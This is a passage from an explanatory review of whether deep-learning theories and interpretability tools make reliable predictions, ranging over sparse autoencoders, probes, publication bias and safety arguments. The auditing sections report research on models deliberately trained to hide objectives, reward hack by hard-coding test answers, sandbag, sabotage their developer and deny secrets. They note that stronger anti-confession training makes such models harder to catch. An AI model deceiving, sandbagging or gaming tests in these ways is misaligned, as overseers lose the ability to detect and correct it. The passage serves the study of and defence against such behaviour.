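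Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but predicted its errors poorly. This is probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

Causal tests run only on familiar inputs can also mislead researchers. Flattening the attention in the bracket networks lowered their accuracy on familiar sequences by an average of 0.6 per cent, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Victoria Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar sequences but fail on unfamiliar ones. If so, a head that seems unnecessary in an ordinary ablation test may still determine how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

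## Sparse autoencoders and blind audits

Researchers have to divide a network into parts before they can describe a circuit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neurons and attention heads, the obvious choices, can both respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. Researchers developed *sparse autoencoders* to find better parts, starting from a theory of why neurons do this.

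### More features than neurons

This theory is *superposition*, the same overlap between features that Liu, Liu and Gore used to predict how loss depends on width. It lets a network store more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the neurons' activity is (1, 0). Its components along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the first feature. When the first two features are present together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so this works well only if features are *sparse*, meaning few are present at once. Superposition also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first neuron's activity changes with all three features.

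If networks store features this way, researchers should be able to recover the features from activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite a list of activations, a, as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and â is the reconstruction. In the original version, training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and the directions d to minimise

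‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers predicted that the learned features would correspond to things a person could recognise, even though nothing in the formula refers to meaning.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model that is active on mentions of living rooms and another that is active on references to women. It also reports some bad descriptions. One feature was very good at identifying places in Italy, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

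This success is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, and people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. Comparisons with random baselines address part of this problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared normal autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values instead of trained. When researchers used five features at a time to classify text, the frozen versions came within 3 to 8 per cent of the fully trained ones. The gap should probably have been larger if learned directions were close to the network's own features and random ones were not.

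### Scoring a description by its predictions

An autoencoder can have a million features, too many for people to check by hand. In 2023, OpenAI automated this checking for ordinary neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of what activated a neuron. GPT-4 also served as the simulator, which used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a set of passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

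The early scores were low, averaging 0.160 on 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026). A correlation of that size accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in activity. In OpenAI's files, the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Chen found that a rule predicting constant activity in those five passages and none in the rest would score 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule, because it hadn't seen the order of the passages. But a description of a neuron should ideally predict its activity better than a rule that ignores both the description and the text.

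Researchers now often score autoencoder features with a test called *fuzzing*. A language model receives a feature's description and some short passages with certain tokens marked, and labels each passage by whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens activate the feature in genuine examples but not in decoys. The score is the average of the accuracy on genuine examples and the accuracy on decoys, so guessing gives 0.5.

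Chen noticed that the software used by Neuronpedia, a public collection of features, usually marks more tokens in decoys than in genuine examples. In a genuine example, it marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the passage's peak activity. In a decoy, it marks as many tokens as show any activity in an average genuine example. For features of GPT-2 small, decoys averaged 3.6 marks and genuine examples averaged 1.9. Given the decoys' number of marks, a rule that only counted marks scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

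Someone taking the test would not know that number, so Chen looked for a rule that did not need it. The rule is to answer yes whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the batch. It scored 0.905 on the data Chen used to find it. In a pre-registered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of features from a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive.

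This shows that a scorer could do well without using the description, but not that the language models had done so. Chen checked one of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, by giving decoys and genuine examples the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to chance, but Llama's hardly changed. Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev on new passages, cut at random positions to remove another structural clue. Jev's predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.331 when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

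The features might still be ranked correctly even if their scores are inflated. Chen registered a test of whether a clue about position changed which features scored best, and it found no such change. But when Chen planted a clue of this kind in real data, the same test missed it in all 200 attempts, so the negative result is weak evidence that the rankings are unaffected.

### Comparisons with linear probes

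Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. By that standard, readable features should help someone do a job better than simpler tools do. The simpler tool usually used for comparison is a linear probe, like those used to read the board in Othello-GPT.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using data unlike the training examples. The probes, which need little compute, did better. Partly because of this result, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

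A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the original activations. This puts a classifier that uses the features at a disadvantage. Supporters hoped such a classifier would make up for this on unfamiliar data, because a rule based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training set. Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders under the conditions that should have favored them most.

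Kantamneni and colleagues tested the same hope more broadly, on 113 classification tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They expected the features to help when there were few training examples, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data.

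Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sparse autoencoders in any of the four conditions. When data were scarce or classes unbalanced, they tried several methods and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Adding sparse autoencoders to the options didn't improve the average result. With wrong labels or unfamiliar test data, a validation set would be misleading, so they compared the autoencoder directly with an ordinary probe, and it did no better. They had expected a different outcome, so they are unlikely to have chosen the tasks or settings to produce this one.

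The living-room feature shows one way such a classifier can fail. On English text, the feature had a 99 per cent chance of ranking a passage that contained the phrase "living room" above one that didn't. When the researchers translated the passages into French, this fell to 64 per cent, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fits the English examples but wrongly predicts that the feature would be active on the French phrase too.

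Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders did slightly better than probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier study used only one data set and a weak baseline. Bricken's team had combined each feature's activity across all the tokens in a passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, autoencoders beat probes that saw only the last token on 19.6 per cent of tasks. After they gave the probes a good way to combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

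They don't consider their results a case against sparse autoencoders in general. Even a perfect list of a network's features might improve classification only a little, since probes already classify well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that some future form of sparse autoencoder could help people understand or control networks.

### The case for discovery

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that classification is the wrong test. Someone who trains a probe must already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Training an autoencoder requires neither, so it might reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

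Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find problems in two data sets. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label in 25 per cent of cases. In the other data set, a feature that responded to punctuation led them to notice that texts written by AI tended to end with a full stop and those written by people with a space. The autoencoders led the researchers to the problems, but they later found that ordinary probes could reveal both, so this doesn't show that they needed autoencoders.

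In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question the argument that discoveries show the value of a related tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. They examined four published cases in which researchers had used the tool to find a possible cause of a model's strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data contained badly translated examples. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

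### A model with a hidden objective

A blind *auditing game* directly tests whether auditors can discover a hidden objective that other researchers have given a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with four teams of auditors. The model's objective involved *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend, and they had also trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

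A success like this is strong evidence because the audit was blind. As in the generalisation contest with hidden networks, the auditors had to commit to an answer before learning the right one. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If there were 100 equally plausible objectives and each team guessed once at random, the chance of three or more correct answers would be about 4 in a million. In an ordinary interpretability study, by contrast, researchers usually know the behaviour they want to explain, and there may be no independent record of its cause.

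However, the result is evidence for everything the auditors did, not for any one tool. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of tools from those of skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes how researchers got around this by giving the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. The agents could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools.

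A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training data by meaning were key to winning the game. This is some of the best evidence that interpretability tools are useful, but it comes from one model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

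### Success rates with and without internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising proposed AI regulations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is easier than giving a single answer.

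| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

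Only the last of these tools uses the model's internals, and it did worst because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Five internal tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the average was 3 to 4 points lower than with chat alone.

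The sparse autoencoder did lead to some discoveries that the averages don't show. The agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts with each of three other tools.

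In other cases, the agent had relevant evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same autoencoder.

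Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had more success with tools that examine a model's internals. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Sparse autoencoders and another internal tool generally raised the rate at which an AI auditor uncovered the secret. Methods that needed no access to the internals did better, with success rates above 90 per cent for two of the three kinds of secret.

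In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked auditors to predict a model's decisions, which is closer to the tests of circuits on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. The auditor, an AI agent, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

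Some of these models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were absent or false, accuracy improved by 3 to 5 percentage points with the best internal tools, which measured how sensitive the decision was to each piece of information. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, apparently because their output mostly reflected the information the model had received rather than which parts of it affected the decision.

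Auditors also need to recognise harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. The auditors received five models and had to work out which ones were *sandbagging*, or hiding their abilities during tests. At first they classified only one correctly and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

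After the game, both sides worked together and found that several other methods, including sparse autoencoders, showed promise. Taylor and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that the auditors could have won. By then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, and the researchers had time to try many methods and settings. Without the blind phase, readers might have seen only the promising results.

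Auditors have done better with models that don't hide their intentions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which one person and an AI agent audited five models. The auditors identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so this result is weak evidence of how well auditors would do with a model that does.

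### Planted objectives and natural ones

Auditing games need a planted objective so that the right answer is known. But planting one usually means brief extra training on a narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an early draft of their study. Some of their models had trained on little except material related to the secret, and internal tools looked unrealistically effective on one of them. They retrained these models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

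How a behaviour is planted also affects how often auditors find it. In Sheshadri's study, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that make clinical decisions. Auditors found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. Their success without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

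Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a function call in a short program. The function was defined as randomNum(max, min), and the model's answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were the main cause.

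They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They already knew the true answers from running each altered prompt repeatedly. The agent saw the conversation and could use one of three tools for examining the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and even after another AI model had worked overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

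All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for such concepts. In natural cases, the cause is usually something in the prompt. A tool might show that the model is representing both the parameter names and the range of numbers, but an auditor can already see both in the conversation. The auditor needs to know whether one affects the other, and the tools hardly ever showed this.

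Planted objectives aren't always easier to find than ones a model acquires by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training can produce a model whose behaviour is better hidden. Karvonen's test also left out methods that alter activations, because they would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It covered only causes that changing the prompt could reveal. Tools that examine a model's internals would be most valuable for other causes, such as an internal representation of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output, but researchers have no independent way to check whether the tools are right about those.

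## The cases compared

The nine cases range from forecasts of a single number to claims about how all networks learn. Most involved several predictions, and for each case the table gives one that had a clear or influential test.

| Prediction | When its authors fixed it | Precision | Reach beyond the data behind it | Outcome | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final loss | Shortly after training began, by OpenAI's account | One number | At least 10,000 times the compute | Almost exactly right | OpenAI |
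| GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems | Before training ended, in an unpublished record | A number for each group of problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | Close for most groups, too high for the easiest | OpenAI |
| The scaling exponent, from text statistics | After the runs that supplied one of its inputs | A number with a margin of error | Little, since the same runs served both purposes | Good for smaller amounts of text, less good overall | The same team |
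| Under μP, the best learning rate stays the same as networks get wider | By 2022, before the independent tests | Exact | Networks several thousand times larger | Mostly right, but probably not for the stated reason | The theorists, then other groups |
| Gradient descent finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm | 2017, before the decisive tests | Exact | Fewer known entries and more factors | Wrong | Other groups |
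| Networks in general compress their input late in training | 2017, before the tests on other networks | Direction of change | Other activation functions, larger networks | Disputed; varies with the network and the measurement | Mainly other groups |
| Networks that have grokked lose the ability when they train on too few examples | Before the experiment, by the team's account | A new phenomenon, with a threshold of unknown size | The same kind of small network, trained in a new way | Right | The same team |
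| Networks with hierarchical heads follow the nesting rule for brackets | In the same paper as the test | One of two rules for each network | Inputs of a kind missing from the training data | Usually right, but general statistics did slightly better | The same team |
| Sparse autoencoders help classifiers when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unfamiliar | Before the tests, by the team's account | Direction of change | 113 tasks | No consistent benefit | Researchers who had expected a benefit |

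The predictions about GPT-4's loss, the transfer of learning rates and ungrokking held up well. Two others failed: a conjecture that other groups tested and a widespread hope about sparse autoencoders. The remaining four had mixed or disputed results. No team reported an outright failure when it was the only one to test its own theory.

### Averages, distance and size

The most accurate predictions mostly concern averages. For example, a forecast can be right about a language model's loss without being right about any particular sentence. Simon and colleagues expect theory to work best at the level of averages. They compare a theory describing everything about a network to a map as large as the world, which would be little use.

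But some averages are hard to predict, such as the gap between training and test error. Researchers have tried dozens of measures without finding one that predicts it reliably. Simon and colleagues themselves warn that most aggregate statistics don't obey a simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Some predictions about specific cases have also succeeded. Flipping one disc in Othello-GPT's internal board changed its predicted moves almost exactly as expected, and inserting "@@" made Claude 3.5 Haiku miss line breaks. In both cases, the researchers had already found the part of the network they would disturb.

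The distance between the known cases and the new one often matters less than whether anything else changes. The forecast of GPT-4's loss was accurate across a ten-thousandfold gap in compute, while many of the downward trends in the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed in a model with only about five times the compute of any in the contest. OpenAI used the same training methods for GPT-4 as for the small models. Predictions got worse when researchers changed something that had been constant. The living-room feature failed on French text, and the hierarchical heads were a worse guide to networks with untried training settings.

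Keeping everything else constant doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for models of every size, which was one reason its scaling law was inaccurate.

Theories have not always done better on small networks than on large ones. The nuclear norm conjecture failed on tables with two rows and two columns, while the best learning rate carried over to a network with 10 billion parameters. Other cases do favor small networks. The evidence for ungrokking and central flows comes from them, and the evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is weaker for large models.

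Simon and colleagues expect their kind of theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. Many of its results describe limits such as infinite width, so they should be more accurate for larger networks. The underlying belief, which they call the *discretisation hypothesis*, is that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid in a computer simulation. If so, a network's finite size saves computation but generally makes its performance worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

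### Correct predictions and their reasons

Several predictions came true although the reasoning behind them was wrong or incomplete. The learning rate transferred under μP even though the alignment the derivation assumes soon disappeared. Simon and colleagues count this transfer as a success for theory but say the theory doesn't fully explain it. They cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the network converge at modest widths and largely determine the best settings, which would help explain why tuning a narrow network works.

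The hierarchical heads are similar, since some of them seemed to suppress the rule they predicted. In the information bottleneck experiments, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby detected a real change in their networks, but it was clustering rather than a loss of information.

Researchers have learned most about why a result occurs when they tested a step in the argument as well as its conclusion. Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer models the one piece of information that, in their account, those models lacked. Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment assumed in μP. In both cases, correctly predicting the final number would not have shown which explanation was right.

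### Why the tally is not a success rate

Three of the nine cases were clear successes, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often theories of deep learning succeed. The cases are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and most of the predictions became public only because the team that made them chose to publish.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers make 100 predictions, of which 40 come true. They publish 90 per cent of the successes and 15 per cent of the failures. Readers see 36 successes and 9 failures, so the success rate looks like 80 per cent when it is really 40. The general rule is

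published odds of success = true odds × (chance of publishing a success / chance of publishing a failure)

The true odds of success here are 40 to 60. Successes are six times as likely as failures to be published, so the published odds are 240 to 60, or 4 to 1.

A ratio of six is high but not absurd. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* cites an analysis by Franco and colleagues of 249 studies in seven disciplines. Researchers published 61.5 per cent of the studies with strong positive findings and 20.5 per cent of those with null findings, a ratio of three.

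| How many times likelier a success is to appear | Published rate when the true rate is 40% | True rate when the published rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 57% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |

Researchers can also make a failure look like a success by revising a theory to fit the result and then presenting the result as a prediction. With Franco's ratio of three, doing this for 17 of the 60 failures would raise the published success rate from 67 to about 80 per cent.

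Psychology allows a direct comparison between standard papers and *registered reports*, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was confirmed in 96 per cent of 152 standard papers but in only 44 per cent of 71 registered reports. They think a plausible reason is that registered reports have less publication bias and fewer false positives. Researchers might also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

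### Choosing the hypothesis after the results

Psychologists use the term *HARKing* for forming a hypothesis after the results are known and presenting it as if it had been held all along. In machine learning, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), it can mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising one. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu et al., 2019) describes a version called "grad student descent", in which students change a network by trial and error until its score improves enough to publish, and then somebody devises an explanation. Gencoglu and colleagues argue from their own experience of the field and don't measure how common this is.

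The choice of question can decide whether a result looks impressive, even when the data and the model are fixed. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) give an example from social media in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100 per cent of the time, because very few posts do. If the task is instead to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks might publish only the first result.

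Researchers have similar room for choice when they compare their method with rival ones. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. They found that 76 of the articles (93 per cent) claimed to do better than standard methods, and that 60 of those 76 had compared their method with a weak version of the standard one. Lee (2026) recounts the review in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*.

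Replication can catch some of these problems. Gencoglu and colleagues cite researchers who made a new test set for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, and found that existing networks were 4 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. Years of tuning may have fitted the networks to the old test images, but similar work on a larger collection suggested a less worrying explanation, that the new images were slightly harder.

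AI systems now greatly reduce the work of replication. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers. It reproduced 77 per cent of the numerical claims and 80 per cent of the qualitative ones, as judged by a separate grading procedure. Such checks show whether a reported result is correct, but they can't recover experiments that authors left out or show whether the theory came before the result.

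### What happened to pre-registration

Pre-registration addresses both omissions. Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers record the question, the data and the measure of success before training any model, and then record the chosen model before testing it. They interviewed machine-learning researchers who tried this protocol on a practice problem, and several might have overestimated their model's accuracy without it.

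A group of researchers tried to build pre-registration into publishing with workshops at NeurIPS. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that reviewers judged a proposal by its arguments and experimental design, before there were any results. The authors then ran the experiments and could publish the outcome whether positive or negative. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, the 2020 workshop led to 23 full papers, listed in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020).

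The next year's workshop went less well. The organisers' page, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due in spring 2022. The computer science bibliography dblp lists only three of the ten in the volume of results, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). Its page for the whole series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no later volumes.

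The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest after a disappointing result. Outsiders can't tell which, so the promise to publish failures only partly solved the problem of missing ones. The public list of proposals did make the gap visible. Most of the proposals, judging by their titles, concerned new methods or benchmarks, so even a complete set of results would have revealed little about theories of why networks behave as they do.

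A few researchers have kept full records on their own. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) tested whether language models resemble physical systems in ways that would make them easier to compress. An AI agent ran the computations. Lu expected most of the analogies to hold, but 17 of the 18 concluded studies were negative. One analogy implied a sparsity score of 0.55 to 0.75, but the measured score was 0.054. Another implied a correlation of at least 0.65, but the measured correlation was 0.016.

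Lu registered the predictions, but the measurements still contained errors. In some of the data, an average of 84 per cent of the text positions turned out to be padding, which carries no text. After Lu excluded the padding, a different curve fitted best in most of the attention heads examined, and a correlation that had passed its registered test fell from 0.52 to 0.05.

Lu had 1 success in 18, a far lower rate than in *Natural Ungrokking* and *LawKAN*, where about 65 per cent of the predictions passed. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Lu counted whole studies and the other two counted single predictions, some of them easy. But all three records include failures, and the wide range suggests that there is no typical success rate, since a bold analogy from another field and a small extension of an earlier experiment have very different chances of success.

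### The dispute over the field's record

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. They point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They want the theory to make falsifiable, quantitative predictions about averages. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that deep learning's success is recent, that researchers now have far more to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

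They are partly assessing their own work, since they include Jacot, who helped introduce the neural tangent kernel, Cohen, who helped discover the edge of stability, and Michaud, who helped develop the theory of learning as separate skills. They nevertheless acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably calculate scaling exponents from first principles in realistic settings, an ability they call a decisive test of any theory of scaling. They list this among ten open problems that they expect researchers to solve within a decade.

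One reviewer of the paper at first thought that theorists had mostly used learning mechanics to derive things experimenters already knew. The reviewer also thought that it had produced little of practical use apart from rules for scaling hyperparameters, and that even those could have come from experiments or a simple toy model. After reading more of the literature, the reviewer decided this was too harsh, because the rules came from years of cumulative work on infinitely wide networks by several groups. That work had made refutable predictions that later held up in practice. But the reviewer still thought researchers were far from a theory that explains why large networks generalise, why some architectures work better than others, and which features a network will learn.

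The nine cases support the reviewer's revised view better than the paper's confident title. Learning-rate transfer is a success, and central flows predict the path of training in small networks without fitted constants. The other evidence that theory can predict results in advance is weaker. Scaling laws forecast well, but researchers fitted them before anyone could explain them. Experimenters found the edge of stability before theorists could explain it, and the neural tangent kernel described infinitely wide networks correctly but real networks poorly. A theory that predicted the scaling exponent for a new text dataset before anyone had trained on it would strengthen Simon and colleagues' case much more than another derivation of a known curve.

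The two sides disagree less about what such a theory would cover. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They leave the meaning of a network's features and circuits to mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative. The reviewer concludes that even if learning mechanics achieved everything its supporters hope for, it would not show an auditor which algorithms a particular network had learned.

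## What the record means for safety arguments

A developer that wants to release a powerful model needs a reason to believe it won't do serious harm. A *safety argument* is a structured case, based on stated evidence, that a system will not cause a specified harm. The evidence might be that researchers examined the model's internals and found nothing dangerous. When the evidence comes from a model's internals, the argument relies on several predictions at once.

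### The argument in four steps

The simplest version concerns a single harmful tendency, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model.

1. A tool can find the mechanism that produces this tendency.
2. If this model had such a mechanism, the tool would have found it.
3. Investigators used the tool on this model and found no such mechanism.
4. Their conclusion will still hold when people use the model.

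If each of the four steps had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 66 per cent. That isn't the chance that the model is safe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails. But it shows how strong the evidence for each step has to be.

| Step | Prediction that would support it | Closest result so far |
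|---|---|---|
| The tool finds the mechanism | Altering the mechanism changes the behaviour in the way the explanation implies | Confirmed for harmless behaviour, such as Othello moves and line breaks |
| It would have found one if present | In blind tests, auditors find nearly every planted fault and accuse few harmless models | With internal tools, auditors found fewer than half of the planted behaviours on average |
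| Investigators found none | A second, wider search also finds none | Anthropic later found an incident that its first search of transcripts had missed |
| The conclusion holds in use | Predictions based on familiar inputs come true on unfamiliar ones | Usually better than chance, but far from reliable |

Researchers have had the most success finding mechanisms, but mainly for behaviour they can define exactly, such as making legal moves in Othello. Deception is harder to define, and a model might deceive people using mechanisms that also have harmless uses, such as working out what a reader already believes.

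The last step is the most demanding. Sharkey and colleagues use a definition of understanding that includes predicting a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", and they think the field is still far from most of its goals.

### Why absence is the hardest claim

One clear example can show that a model has a harmful mechanism. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful tendency. Their tool never raises a false alarm, and it would find the tendency with probability s if it were there. After a search that finds nothing,

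P(present | nothing found) = 0.10 × (1 − s) / [0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90]

| Chance that the tool finds the tendency if present (s) | Chance that the tendency is present after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 47% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first three values of s are success rates from the auditing games. The first is for a single AI agent in Marks's game. The second and third are for agents auditing Sheshadri's easiest models, with chat alone and with chat plus an internal tool. A search with tools like these that finds nothing should therefore reassure investigators only a little, whereas finding the tendency would confirm that it exists.

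These rates apply to planted faults. Nobody can measure s for natural faults, because there is no list of a model's real faults to compare with the tool's findings. Investigators might instead estimate how much of the model they have examined. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts.

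Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out a deceptive circuit, whether 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent. One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent could run only that part of the model and leave out any deceptive circuit in the rest. Nanda answered that the part they kept might still contain things they had missed. A sparse autoencoder's features may not mean quite what their descriptions suggest, and the exact strength of each feature can carry extra information. Many parts that make sense individually might also do something unexpected together.

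Another reader doubted that any explanation so far accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

### The rule of three

Behavioural tests can also find nothing, and there is a simple way to calculate what this implies. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

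(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

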